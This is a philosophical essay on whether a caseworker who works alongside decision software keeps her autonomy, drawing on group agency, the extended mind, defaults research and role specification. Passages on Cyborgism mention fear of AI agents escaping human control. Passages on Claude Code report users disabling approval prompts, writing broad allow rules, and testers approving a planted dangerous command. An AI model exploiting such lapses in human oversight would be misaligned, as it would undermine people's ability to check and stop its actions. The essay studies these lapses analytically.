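The philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari give reasons to doubt that we can protect the caseworker just by insisting that she uses the software and is not part of it. They distinguish "social subjection", in which a person is a worker or user facing a machine outside herself, from "machinic enslavement", in which people are pieces of the machine, alongside its tools and other equipment. Lazzarato's *The Machine* explains that a person is enslaved in this sense when she is a cog that helps the machine to run, whether or not anyone owns her.

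Deleuze and Guattari thought that modern technology makes people users of a system and inputs to it at the same time. In their example of television, a viewer is a user because she watches programmes and the broadcaster addresses her as a member of its public. She is also an input because her responses feed back into the system. They did not think being a user was more humane than being an input.

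Ruth, the caseworker, could easily be in both positions. When she signs a refusal, the office treats her as the person who decided. But the office may also retrain the software on her approvals. If she is tired and approves some refusals without reading them, the software may then rank similar refusals more highly for everybody, including Ruth on the mornings when she reads carefully. She controls her decision on each file, but not how that decision changes the software.

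This is a real loss of control, and an override button doesn't prevent it. But it doesn't support the argument's conclusion. If a person can be a user and a part of the system at the same time, being a part does not stop her from also making decisions. Deleuze and Guattari would not have been reassured, because they saw the responsible individual worker as a product of capitalism. But that origin would make her values inauthentic only if it involved distortion.

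### Two kinds of control over one result

The argument's weakest step is the fourth, from "the system controls the outcome" to "the person does not control what she does". It treats control as a fixed quantity, so that whatever control the system has, the person lacks. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how two parties can control the same event. They wanted to show that groups can be responsible for what their members do, but their reasoning applies here too.

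When water is heated in a closed flask until the flask breaks, some particular molecule strikes the glass where it cracks. But once the water is boiling, a break is nearly certain, and if that molecule had missed, another would have cracked the glass. In List and Pettit's terms, the boiling "programs for" the break, which explains why it happens, and the molecule implements it, which explains how. An organisation can likewise arrange its rules so that some member or other will carry out a decision. The organisation controls which result occurs, while the member who acts controls how it comes about and, unlike the molecule, can decline to act.

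Some critics object that the group has no real control because only its members act, just as only the molecules push on the glass. That objection is a problem for anyone who wants to hold groups responsible, but it doesn't help the argument against autonomy, because if the critics are right, the members have all the control.

List and Pettit's reply therefore refutes the general claim that one party's control excludes another's, but it doesn't establish whether the member's share of control is worth having. Imagine two versions of the caseworker's office. In the first, her override is final. In the second, the software quietly passes any file she overrides to one colleague after another until somebody approves the original recommendation. Her screen and button are the same in both. But in the second office she is like the molecule, because a recommended refusal will go out whatever she decides.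 She controls only whether it goes out under her name, which matters to her conscience but doesn't help the applicant.

A quota can have almost the same effect without any rerouting. If overriding a recommendation takes forty minutes and approving it takes one, the office can predict how most files will end, and she controls only the order in which she carries out the steps.

The reply also fails when she goes along out of fear. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) requires members to give only their "intentional, if not always voluntary, acquiescence". So a frightened employee can still fully qualify as a member of a group agent. She acts knowingly and on purpose, which may be enough for the group to act through her but is not enough to make her independent.

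Shared control would help her if the legislature and the office set the rules for who is entitled to benefits and she decided whether this applicant qualifies. She would then control the result in the particular case even though the office controls the general policy, much as jurors control the verdict in a trial that the court runs.

### When the machine is part of the person

The extended-mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998, suggests that the caseworker and the software may not be separate parties. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes their main example. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has dementia, so he looks up the address in a notebook he relies on, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does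 for him what Inga's memory does for her.

They generalised this into the "parity principle", which *Extended active inference* quotes. Under this principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside the head. Later supporters of the thesis dropped the requirement of similarity. As *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains, they hold that a tool can extend the mind by doing something the brain does not do, if the brain and the tool work together in a process that would be different without the tool.

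Clark has since applied these ideas to language models. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". He also sees dangers. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes his proposal for "extended cognitive hygiene", habits of scrutiny that keep the thinking we hand to machines from damaging our own.

If the software is part of the caseworker's mind, its influence on her decision threatens her self-government no more than Otto's notebook threatens his. The argument against autonomy would then rest on a mistake, because the software would be one of her own faculties rather than a rival to her.

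Philosophers still dispute whether tools can be parts of minds. Critics such as Frederick Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert say that thinking can depend on a tool without the tool becoming part of the thinking. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right, their reply helps the caseworker less than it seems to. They count an object as part of the mind only if it is reliably available and easy to access, and the person automatically endorses what it provides. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that automatic endorsement is also the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. A person who uses a language model well checks its answers, so the model does not meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions for being part of that person's mind.

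On this view, Joan, who gladly approves everything in the benefits office, comes closest to having the software as part of her mind. Ruth, who reads the file and sometimes disagrees, is further from it. If having the software as part of her mind guaranteed a worker's autonomy, Joan would be more autonomous than Ruth, which is an awkward result because Joan's managers had rigged her training.

Otto's notebook seems harmless because Otto writes the entries himself. If his landlord could get into his flat at night and alter them, the notebook would still be as available and as trusted as before. It might therefore still count as part of Otto's memory, even though his landlord could edit it. Software suppliers and managers have roughly the same power over people who rely on their systems, because they can change a ranking overnight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers José Hernández-Orallo and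 Karina Vold's concept of an "AI extender", which does not require automatic endorsement. The concept also covers risks that a notebook hardly presents, including manipulation through the tool and the gradual loss of the ability that the tool extends.

The thesis does have one useful consequence for people in her position. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that anyone who systematically disrupts a person's active reasoning with an AI system owes a justification in proportion to what they are cutting off. The paper holds that this is true even if the system only supports her thinking and is not part of it. An office that changes the ranking without notice is therefore interfering with its caseworkers' reasoning, and should have to explain why. The paper adds that users often have evidence that institutions lack about whether their reliance is productive or harmful,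 which is a good reason to ask the caseworkers.

### Who is part of whom

The software may be part of the caseworker, she may be part of it, or both may be parts of the office. Existing tests for extended minds don't settle this. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes three criteria for when AI has gone from modelling a user's thinking to being part of it: the two adapt to each other, the AI does the same job as the mental function, and the two are causally coupled. By these criteria, the caseworker might be part of the office's thinking as easily as the software is part of hers. She and the office's software may adapt to each other, she does a job that an automatic approval could do, and her clicks cause the office's letters to go out.

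Both could be true, just as a department belongs to a company and has teams of its own. Asking what each party contributes is more informative. An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act, and different parties can supply each of these. Someone who hires a consultant sets the goal and pays for the planning. An employee usually receives the goal and supplies much of the rest. In the caseworker's office, the legislature supplies the goal, the software increasingly supplies both the understanding of the file and the plan, and on a bad day the caseworker only presses the button.

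A person who contributes little may still be in charge, however. The consultant's client may do hardly any of the thinking, but she can reject the plan, ask for a different one and end the contract. Those three powers are a better guide to who is part of whom, at least for the purposes of autonomy:

- When the parties disagree, whose answer stands?
- Who can change how the other works?
- Who can end the arrangement, and at what cost?

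Joan's managers can overrule her, retrain her and dismiss her. She has none of these powers over them, and her only power over the software is to override it, which could get her fired. In this sense, she is part of the office's system, and the software is hardly part of hers. A freelance translator might use the same kind of language model, but she corrects its drafts, adjusts its instructions and can change suppliers at any time. Her position is the opposite of Joan's, even though the model may do a larger share of her work than the software does of Joan's.

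Rovane (2014) would object that this comparison takes the individual human agent for granted. List and Pettit hold that groups can be agents in their own right and that individual human beings are persons by nature, but Rovane thinks they can't consistently hold both. In her view, somebody is a single agent because of rational unity, which means roughly that their thoughts and plans fit together from one point of view. This unity comes from effort and will rather than from nature, and it can arise in a group, in a whole human life or in only part of one. The thinking that a member does for the group therefore belongs to the group's point of view, and the member's own point of view includes somewhat less.

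On this view, the caseworker might not be present at her desk as a separate person. Her working hours would belong to the office's mind, and she would resume her own life after work. That is too pessimistic as a general description of work, but it does happen, and Rovane's emphasis on effort suggests how to recognise it. If a file bothers the caseworker on the way home because of something she cares about, and she reopens it in the morning, her work is still connected to the rest of her life.

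### Steering from inside a joint process

*Cyborgism*, a 2023 proposal, describes a partnership in which the person would hold all three powers. It came from people working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. They wanted to use language models to speed up their research, but thought building autonomous research assistants was dangerous because the same work would help create agents that could escape human control.

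Their alternative relied on early language models, which, before further training, only predict how a text is likely to continue. They called such a model a "simulator" and held that it has no preferences of its own to steer the text towards a goal, so a person can supply the direction. The tool they recommended, Loom, displays the model's continuations as a branching tree. The user reads several branches, prunes those that drift off topic, and generates new text from any point she likes. With practice she learns how the model tends to behave and can guide it more precisely. She and the model think together, but, in their words, "the human is the only one steering".

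Other researchers objected that steering also happens inside the model. A Loom user chooses between branches, but the model determines which branches there are. Suppose the caseworker asks a language model for three drafts of a refusal letter. All three imply that the applicant was dishonest, and she picks the gentlest. She has steered, but only within limits set by the model's training, and she may not have noticed them. A model doesn't need preferences to have this effect.

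In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the term "midtended" for cognition that falls between intended creation, which the maker directs from within, and extended processes, which draw on resources outside the body. The term suits cases in which a model finishes a sentence before its writer has quite decided what to say. She can't compare the result with what she meant, because she had not yet meant anything definite. But she can still ask whether she stands by it, which is all the authenticity condition requires, provided that nobody has distorted her reflection.

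The claim that only the human steers is therefore true if steering means pursuing a goal, but false if it means influencing where the text goes. Loom still compares well with most AI products because it shows the user alternatives that a single polished answer would hide, so she can see some of the choices the model would otherwise have made for her.

The claim is much weaker for the AI that most people use today. *Cyborgism* itself warns that further training tends to make a model more goal-directed, so that everything the user receives passes through the model's own preferences and biases. Companies now sell agents that have had a lot of this training. A person who sends one of OpenAI's Dots to find a flight is using the kind of system that the proposal was meant to avoid.

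Its supporters foresaw two other ways it could fail. Nobody had a precise account of what agency is, so they might build a joint process in which the human was not really the source of agency. And even if the human did steer, others would be tempted to record her choices and use the data to train a system to make them in her place.

### Merging as cells did with mitochondria

Some people think humans should go beyond working closely with AI and merge with it. Their model is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that moved into other cells more than a billion years ago, and now mitochondria and their host cells can't live without each other.

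Advocates of merger reason by elimination. People and powerful AI might be enemies, or people might keep AI as a slave, isolate it as an adviser, or submit to it as a god. Advocates argue that each arrangement is unstable or leaves people with no influence. Enemies would fight until one side won, competition would reward whoever gave the slave or adviser more freedom, and a god would have no lasting reason to keep the people who depend on it. The remaining option is partnership, in which neither side can function alone. Advocates add that central coordinators such as brains last only if their signals suit the cells they coordinate, and that AI would be under similar pressure to suit people.

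The biology is sound, but it gives little support to the idea that a part keeps its autonomy. Most of the genes that once belonged to the mitochondrion's ancestors have disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus, so the nucleus now controls most of what mitochondria are made of. Cells also break down individual mitochondria that stop working properly. A cell needs mitochondria, but no particular one. Caseworkers could be in much the same position. Even if an office can't run without caseworkers, it can run without any one of them, so the office's need for caseworkers protects an individual only if her colleagues will act together on her behalf.

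The point about coordinators has a similar gap. A brain has to keep its cells alive and reasonably healthy, but it doesn't have to consult them. An AI system that kept people comfortable might be just as stable, and their comfort wouldn't be evidence that they governed themselves. Merger also removes the power to leave, which independence requires. A partner who can't survive a separation has little to bargain with, unless the other partner needs her just as much.

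Some advocates propose safeguards such as requiring several independent human-supervised systems to approve important actions, giving human feedback veto power, and keeping many competing AI suppliers. These are good ideas, but they protect people by dividing power, so a society could adopt all of them without merging with anything.

### Which kinds of coupling defeat autonomy

Being part of a larger system does not by itself rule out a person's autonomy. The argument for the opposite view fails because a system can control a policy, or ensure that a decision gets made, while the person controls what is decided. But some ways of connecting a person to a system do take away her autonomy in the task concerned.

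| How the caseworker is connected to the system | Does it defeat her autonomy in the task? |
|---|---|
| She serves a goal that others set, but her judgement decides each file | No |
| The system reaches the same result whatever she decides | Yes: she controls only how it comes about |
| She cannot do the work without the software, but can tell whether its results are right | No: Otto needs his notebook too |
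| She can no longer tell whether its results are right | Yes: she lacks competence |
| She relies on it only because managers hid its record, and would reject her reliance if she knew | Yes: her reliance is not authentic |
| Her managers can punish her for overriding it or for asking to work without it | Yes: she lacks independence |
| Her approvals retrain the software without her knowledge | Not for the present file, but she does not govern her effect on later ones |

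Entanglement is a harder case, because nobody may be able to say whether a given judgement came from the caseworker or from the AI system. The judgement may still be her own. People who have been married for forty years often can't say which of them first held an opinion they now share. The caseworker keeps her autonomy only if she can still step back from the joint process, look at what it has produced and change course, however smoothly she and the software work together. Milgram's description of the agentic state as "not freely reversible" is useful here, even though his theory is doubtful.

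## Whether leaving your role unspecified hands it to the prevailing incentives

A caseworker can govern herself even though other people set her office's goal, provided that her judgement decides something. In many offices, though, nobody has said what it decides. Imagine that she started the job without anyone telling her when to override the software, and that she never asked. Six months later she has a settled way of working. One argument holds that the office's incentives produced it, and that she let them do so by saying nothing:

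1. A role in a running system always acquires some content. Files arrive every morning, the caseworker does something with each, and what she regularly does is her role in practice.
2. If she doesn't supply that content, whoever optimises the system will supply it through quotas, presets and rewards.
3. Content supplied in this way is not self-given.
4. So if she leaves her role unspecified, she hands it to others and does not govern herself in it.

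Abdicating means giving up a power one holds. According to the argument, the caseworker has abdicated without noticing, because nobody had to overrule her or change her mind.

### Kierkegaard's captain and Sartre's pupil

The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard gave an early version of the argument in the second volume of *Either/Or* (1843). Its speaker, Judge William, writes to a younger friend who treats life's decisions as a game and tells anyone who asks for advice that they will regret either choice. The judge answers with the example of a captain who has to turn his ship. The captain may tell himself he can take either course, but the ship keeps moving while he thinks, so both are equally open only for an instant. Someone who forgets this ends up with no choice to make, "because others have chosen for him".

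The friend considered becoming a parson, and for half a year he went to church three times every Sunday and wrote sermons. Then he studied acting with the same passion, and after that he considered law. After a year and a half he was wondering whether to become a hairdresser or a bank teller. Judge William thinks delay makes a choice harder, because a person keeps living in some way in the meantime and later has to undo it. A caseworker who has approved everything for six months has the same difficulty. If she starts overriding the software, she will have to explain to her supervisor why she has slowed down, and perhaps to herself why earlier applicants didn't get the same care.

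This supports the claim that a role takes shape even if its holder decides nothing. It gives less support to the claim that the people running the system shape it. Judge William is writing about how to live, not about job descriptions, and he adds that "obscure powers" within the person may make the postponed choice. Ruth's habit of approving files unread when she is tired is an example, because no manager designed it.

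The judge helps explain why roles tend to fill up with one kind of content. He thinks a man who saw his profession merely as a list of appointments to keep would make a poor civil servant. Yet the state requires only what is external and tangible, and assumes the rest. Likewise, a benefits office can count the files a caseworker clears more easily than the ones she thought about. If nobody decides what her role is for, her managers will mostly reward what they can count.

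Judge William's advice doesn't require anyone to leave such institutions, so the caseworker could follow it in her current job. The University of Copenhagen's *Either/Or. Part Two* quotes a passage in which he describes the self a person should aim at as "a social self, a civic self", in living contact with particular surroundings.

Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) seems to agree with the judge when he says in *Existentialism Is a Humanism* that "what is not possible is not to choose", but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. The judge thinks a person who fails to choose loses himself to others, whereas Sartre thinks that person has chosen and is completely responsible for the choice.

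In Sartre's view, neither orders nor advice can relieve anyone of this responsibility. An officer who sends men to their deaths may be obeying a higher command, but the command is general, and ten or twenty lives depend on how he interprets it. During the war, one of Sartre's pupils asked him whether to join the Free French forces in England or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. Sartre thought the pupil had largely settled the matter by choosing whom to ask. The pupil could have gone to a priest in the resistance or to one who collaborated, and would have known roughly what each would say.

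If Sartre is right, the caseworker cannot hand over her role and can only pretend to. This is convincing about each approval, because approving a file is something she does, but less convincing about the pattern of approvals. In six months she may have approved more than six thousand files without ever deciding that approving is what she is there for, and she didn't pick the software the way the pupil picked Sartre. She can be responsible for her approvals even if the office's arrangements explain why she approves so much, though how far such arrangements explain what people do is an empirical question.

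### How far presets decide

The best-known evidence comes from 401(k) plans, retirement accounts that American employers run and employees pay into from their wages. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large health care and insurance company that changed its plan in April 1998. Before then, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or telephone, decide how much to pay in, and choose the investments. Afterwards, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out. It put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, and they could change the rate or the fund at any time.

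Madrian and Shea compared employees who had been at the company for three to fifteen months. Of those hired under automatic enrolment, 86% took part in the retirement plan, compared with 37% of those hired in the year before it began. Among participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76% contributed exactly 3% of their pay, a rate that only about 10% of other participants chose.

The preset also affected people who would have joined anyway. Madrian and Shea calculated that if automatic enrolment had only brought in employees who would otherwise have stayed out, about 53% of the new employees would have been contributing 3% of their pay. The actual figure was 65%, so the other 12% would probably have joined without prompting and picked another rate. Most employees who joined on their own had picked a higher one, and the average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%.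 These 12% fit the abdication argument most closely, because they would have made up their own minds if the company hadn't preset a rate.

Madrian and Shea attribute the result partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the preset as advice from the company. An employee who trusted that advice did have her own reason for staying at 3%, although 3% was simply the usual figure for such plans. The preset also did many people good, and participation in the lowest pay group rose from 13% to 80%. That is a strong argument for automatic enrolment, but it doesn't show that those employees governed their saving, since a person can benefit from a decision she didn't make.

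Over a working life the effect is much smaller. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) estimate from nine plans that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by 0.6% of income, compared with an earlier estimate of 2.2% (InvestmentNews, *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*). They point out that employees often change jobs before the employer's contributions fully belong to them, and withdraw much of their savings when they leave. Many also opt out of automatic increases. So a preset can determine what most people do at one step without determining the long-run result, because they make other decisions later. Applicants for benefits have fewer later chances to change the outcome. If the caseworker approves a wrongful refusal, it stands unless somebody appeals.

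How well presets work in general is harder to establish. They are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers people without forbidding anything. A 2022 analysis pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found that nudges changed behaviour by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) that successful studies were much more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones. After correcting for this, they put the average at 0.04. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, which include presets, the correction reduced the estimate from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether they had any average effect.

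The research blog Data Colada argues that the studies are too different for their average to mean anything. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes the same objection to the corrected figure. In one of the pooled studies, cafeteria customers ate more on days when they were served larger portions. The effect came out very large, at 3.08 standard deviations, mainly because so many customers finished their main course that the amounts they ate hardly varied. Measured by calories over the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

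Replication Index also objects that the correction assumes a symmetrical spread of true effects. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. Researchers may have left the failures unpublished, or most nudges may work slightly and a few very well. The published data fit both explanations. Using only the positive results and allowing for selective publication, the blog estimates an average effect of 0.37, with an uncertainty range of 0.14 to 0.60.

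This dispute is evidence against any general law that presets determine what people choose, though it doesn't cast doubt on the result at the company Madrian and Shea studied, where participation more than doubled. Choosing a pension contribution is complicated and dull, and most people do it rarely, which probably makes them unusually willing to accept the preset. The caseworker repeats the same kind of decision dozens of times a day, so people who spend their days approving an AI agent's actions are a better comparison than pension savers.

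### When users of a coding agent changed the preset

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs computer code. In early 2026, by default it asked the user to approve each action. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a study in which Anthropic found that experienced users increasingly switched these requests off. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%.

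These users abandoned the preset, so it did not determine how they used the agent. They also kept paying attention. Beginners interrupted the agent at a rate of 5%, and experienced users at about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted more when something seemed unusual. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had changed from gates to switches. Part of the difference may come from who keeps using the product, since people who disliked the agent would have left before their 750th session.

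Even so, they moved in the direction the product's incentives favoured. Approval requests are tedious and slow the work, so switching them off brings an immediate benefit, while the harm from a missed mistake comes later, if at all. Whether someone changes or keeps a preset therefore doesn't prove whether she governs herself.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the preset. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in a mode where an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The effect on a user depended on what she had specified. If she had pinned a preset of her own, nothing changed. If she had chosen a different setting, Anthropic might ask her once whether she wanted to switch. If she had chosen nothing, she saw a notice and her new sessions started in the automatic mode. This is a clear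 real-world example of the abdication argument, because the company that runs the system decided for the users who had specified nothing.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, but it had serious reasons. Users approved 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many had stopped reading them. The approval rate is weak evidence by itself, since most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, which is more revealing because it suggests that they used their judgement when the question seemed worth it.

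Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding task, the researchers replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects, but that doesn't explain why they refused less often as the session went on.

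### A day with sixty files

We can use invented figures to work out how the caseworker's quota and rewards shape her role. She has 60 files and 480 minutes a day. Approving a recommendation takes 3 minutes. Judging a file independently takes 12, and writing an override takes 15 more. One recommendation in 20 is wrong, so a day's files contain three errors on average. We also assume that independent judgement always catches an error, which is generous given the example of Anthropic's testers.

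Suppose she judges *j* files and approves the others on sight. She will write an override for one in 20 of the files she judges, so her day takes:

12*j* + 15(*j*/20) + 3(60 − *j*) = 180 + 9.75*j* minutes

This reaches 480 minutes when *j* is a little under 31, so she can judge about 30 files and catch about 1.5 of the three errors. Judging all 60 would take 765 minutes, or almost thirteen hours.

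The quota determines half of her role even before any reward or penalty applies. Whatever she decides, she will have to approve about 30 files without reviewing them.

Rewards and penalties affect what she does with the other 30. Suppose that overrides count against her in her appraisal, and that nobody traces missed errors back to her. Judging a file takes her 9.75 extra minutes on average and brings a one-in-20 chance of an override that counts against her, while her managers record no benefit. If she cared only about her appraisal, she would judge no files, finish in three hours and let all three errors through. If she cares about applicants, she may still judge some. But to catch one error she must judge 20 files on average, which takes 195 minutes longer than approving all 20, and correcting that error hurts her appraisal.

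The quota itself may then rise. If most caseworkers approve everything, managers will see their staff clearing 60 files in three hours and may decide that they could handle more. The same calculation gives the results for other quotas:

| Files per day | Files she can judge | Errors she can catch, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | All 1.85 |
| 60 | 30 | 1.5 of 3 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.9 of 5 |
| 160 | 0 | 0 of 8 |

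The longer caseworkers wait to say that judging files is part of their job, the less time they may have to judge them.

Specifying her role would help her even if the quota stayed at 60. Two of the three daily errors might usually fall among 20 files from self-employed applicants, whose income is hard to assess. If she judges those files first and then as many others as she can, she has time for 29 in total and catches about 2.2 errors. If she has no plan and works from the top of a randomly ordered queue until time runs short, the order of the queue determines which applicants get her attention, and she catches about 1.5.

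### Refusing to say what one's role is

Some people leave their role undefined so that nobody can use them. In Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* (1853), a copyist in a Wall Street law office declines to check a copy against the original, saying only that he would prefer not to. He gives no reasons and proposes no other arrangement, and later he stops copying as well. His employer tries persuasion and money, but neither works. The office's incentives don't govern Bartleby, even though he has left his role unspecified.

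So silence doesn't always hand a role to the prevailing incentives, but it may still leave other people to decide what happens next. Bartleby's employer eventually moves to another building to get away from him. Bartleby stays behind, the landlord has him taken to prison as a vagrant, and he dies there. He never offered anyone terms to accept or reject, and Judge William could fairly say that others ended up choosing for him.

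Conscientious objectors are different because they say what they won't do. A caseworker might announce that she will not approve a refusal when the applicant is in hospital and can't reply. Her colleagues can plan around that limit even if she never describes the rest of her job. Since she has partly specified her role, her objection is not a counterexample to the abdication argument. Whether she can realistically object depends on the penalties for refusing.

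### Delegation and abdication

In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends people who let others decide for them, perhaps because they are busy, know too little, or find the decision unpleasant. He argues that forcing them to choose can itself be paternalistic, because it overrides their own decision about what to give their attention to. This is a good reply to the view that self-government requires people to settle every detail of their roles, since a caseworker who had to write a policy for every type of file would have little time to read the files.

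Prunkl's example of the woman who lets a friend choose her groceries supports the same conclusion, but Prunkl adds that if she really had no time to shop, it is less clear that she delegated voluntarily. Everyone depends on other people and on things like electricity, so Prunkl accepts dependence in general and asks whether a particular dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. The caseworker relies on the software for the 30 files she has no time to judge. Whether that is defensible depends on the quota, which she didn't set.

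Prunkl also discusses Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls's "decide-to-delegate" proposal, under which humans choose which decisions to give to AI and can take them back. Prunkl notes that it is unclear whether these humans are users, operators or citizens. The ambiguity matters in the benefits office, where the managers delegated the ranking of files to software and can reverse that decision, but the caseworker had no part in it and cannot reverse it.

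A person delegates rather than abdicates when she knows what she is handing over, could have kept it, and can take it back. An observer often can't tell which she has done. For example, two programmers might both have been using Claude Code's automatic mode since August. One read the notice and left the mode on because she thought its check would catch more than she would late in the day. The other dismissed the notice without reading it. Only the first has delegated, but an observer would see the same settings for both.

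Delegation can also go wrong when the instruction is vague. In a working paper described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Michael Schrage imagines a finance chief facing seventeen open decisions at midnight. By day, the chief wants to challenge assumptions and keep options open, but now just wants to go home. An AI agent told to "clear the queue" would serve the tired wish at the expense of the considered one. Schrage proposes writing down in advance what the agent may decide alone. The proposal is theoretical, and he offers no evidence that it works, but his example fits Ruth. At five o'clock, when she is least likely to stand by the decision, she now chooses which kinds of file she can safely approve on sight. If she chose in the morning, her five o'clock approvals would be closer to delegation.

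### Whether writing the role down helps

Putting the caseworker's role in writing may not help, because the people who control her incentives may also control the document. Suppose the office issues a statement that caseworkers "exercise independent judgement on every file". With a quota of 60 files a day, she can't do that. The statement wouldn't change how she works, but it would leave her worse off, because when a tribunal reversed a refusal, her managers could say that judging the file was her job.

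People also write rules that follow the incentives without being made to. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without asking for approval. Many of these rules were so broad that they let the agent run almost any code. In effect, these users had specified that they would rarely give the approvals the preset required. In the automatic mode, however, the product suspends the broadest rules until the user switches to another mode. That may well be safer, but it shows that whoever runs a system can often override what its users have written.

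A vague role description can sometimes serve a worker better than a precise one. If a caseworker may override a recommendation "where circumstances require", she can excuse an applicant who missed a deadline because his house had flooded. A list of permitted grounds might not mention floods. Employees who "work to rule", doing only what their contracts require, can bring an office almost to a halt, so they must normally do a good deal that nobody has written down. Much of this work presumably comes from skill and professional pride, so incentives don't fill every gap in a role.

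Whether vagueness helps depends on who interprets the role when people disagree about it. Ruth's staff agreement protects her overrides, so she can apply "where circumstances require" as she thinks right. Joan has no such protection, so for her the phrase covers whatever her manager will tolerate, and she has to take a risk to find out what that is. A text can also specify who decides while leaving open what they should decide, as when the law assigns the verdict to jurors but leaves them to judge which witness to believe.

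Many people are in no position to specify their role. If an agency worker on a weekly contract gave her supervisor a list of the decisions she considered hers, she might not get another week. Saying that she gave up control of her role blames her for lacking a power that nobody offered her. Sartre could answer, correctly, that she was free to speak up and lose the job. But she had far more to lose than a colleague who could have settled the matter with an email, and a sensible view of responsibility has to allow for that difference.

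Workers who can't set the terms of their work alone can sometimes do so together. Ruth's staff agreement binds her managers, which her private resolutions could not do. So when we ask whether someone had the chance to specify her role, we should count what she and her colleagues could have done together.

### The argument that survives

Contrary to the original argument, whoever optimises the system won't necessarily supply the content missing from a role. It can also come from tiredness, professional custom, or a quota set years ago by a manager who has since left. Content from outside can also be self-given, which the original argument denied. Almost everyone takes on roles that other people wrote, and by the working standard of autonomy, such content can still become a person's own. An employee who discovers that 3% was merely the usual rate, and decides that it suits her, has made it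 her own.

A more modest argument avoids these mistakes:

1. Someone who works in a running system will settle into a pattern of action, whether or not anyone has decided what it should be.
2. If neither she nor others acting with her have settled her role in a form she can rely on, the pattern will tend towards whatever is easiest and best rewarded, unless conviction, skill or custom holds it in place.
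3. She governs herself in that pattern only if she would stand by it on learning how it arose, and could change it.
4. So leaving her role unspecified puts her self-government at risk, and the risk is greater when the incentives are strong and she doesn't know about them.

A worker who leaves her role unspecified has given up some of her self-government only if she had a real chance to define that role and knowingly or carelessly let it pass. If she had no such chance, she has lost some of her self-government without giving it up, and she has a claim against the people who run the system.

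In the caseworker's office, this divides responsibility for the three daily errors. If errors are spread evenly across the files, about 1.5 of them get through because of the quota, whatever she decides about her role, and her managers are responsible for those. The other 1.5 get through only if she stops judging files altogether. If she can override without penalty and has never asked herself what she is there for, she has abdicated and is responsible for those errors. If each override counts against her, the people who designed her appraisal share the responsibility, and their share grows with the penalty.

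## How to write a role and measure the influence it gives

It is fair to blame a caseworker for letting an error through only if someone had already made catching it her job and given her the time to do it. A role specification states such things explicitly. The caseworker can invoke it when her manager disagrees with her and revise it when it stops working. Without one, her role will tend to drift towards whatever the office rewards.

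### What a specification has to state

A written role should first state which decisions belong to the person who holds it, because she should answer for those and no others. She also needs the power to stop something that is going wrong, even when the decision is someone else's, and enough information and time to use her powers sensibly. The document must also state who may change it and how, because it gives her little protection if her manager can rewrite it at any time.

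Ghanem (2026) reaches a similar list in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* by asking what people still have to do once AI models write software, defend it and test it. Ghanem argues that other machines can do much of the checking, but people should keep authority over what the system is supposed to do, accountability for the results, and the power to halt it as a last resort. An office could easily give its caseworkers the accountability and keep the other two for its managers, so that the caseworkers would take the blame for a system they could neither correct nor stop.

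A specification for the caseworker, as invented as she is, might read:

1. The caseworker decides whether an applicant's evidence meets the legal test. The legislature and the office decide what the test is.
2. She records her own view of a file before the software shows her its ranking.
3. Her decision stands unless a named supervisor reverses it and gives her written reasons.
4. She answers for the files she has judged. The office answers for all other files, and for mistakes she makes because it withheld information.
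5. She may hold any refusal for five working days while a colleague looks at it. If she finds the same mistake in three files, she may suspend the software's recommendations of that kind until someone has investigated.
6. She sees the whole file, a warning if it is unlike the files the software learned from, and the result of any appeal.
7. She receives no more than 37 files a day.
8. Changes to this document need the agreement of the staff's representatives. A software update that alters the rankings counts as a change.

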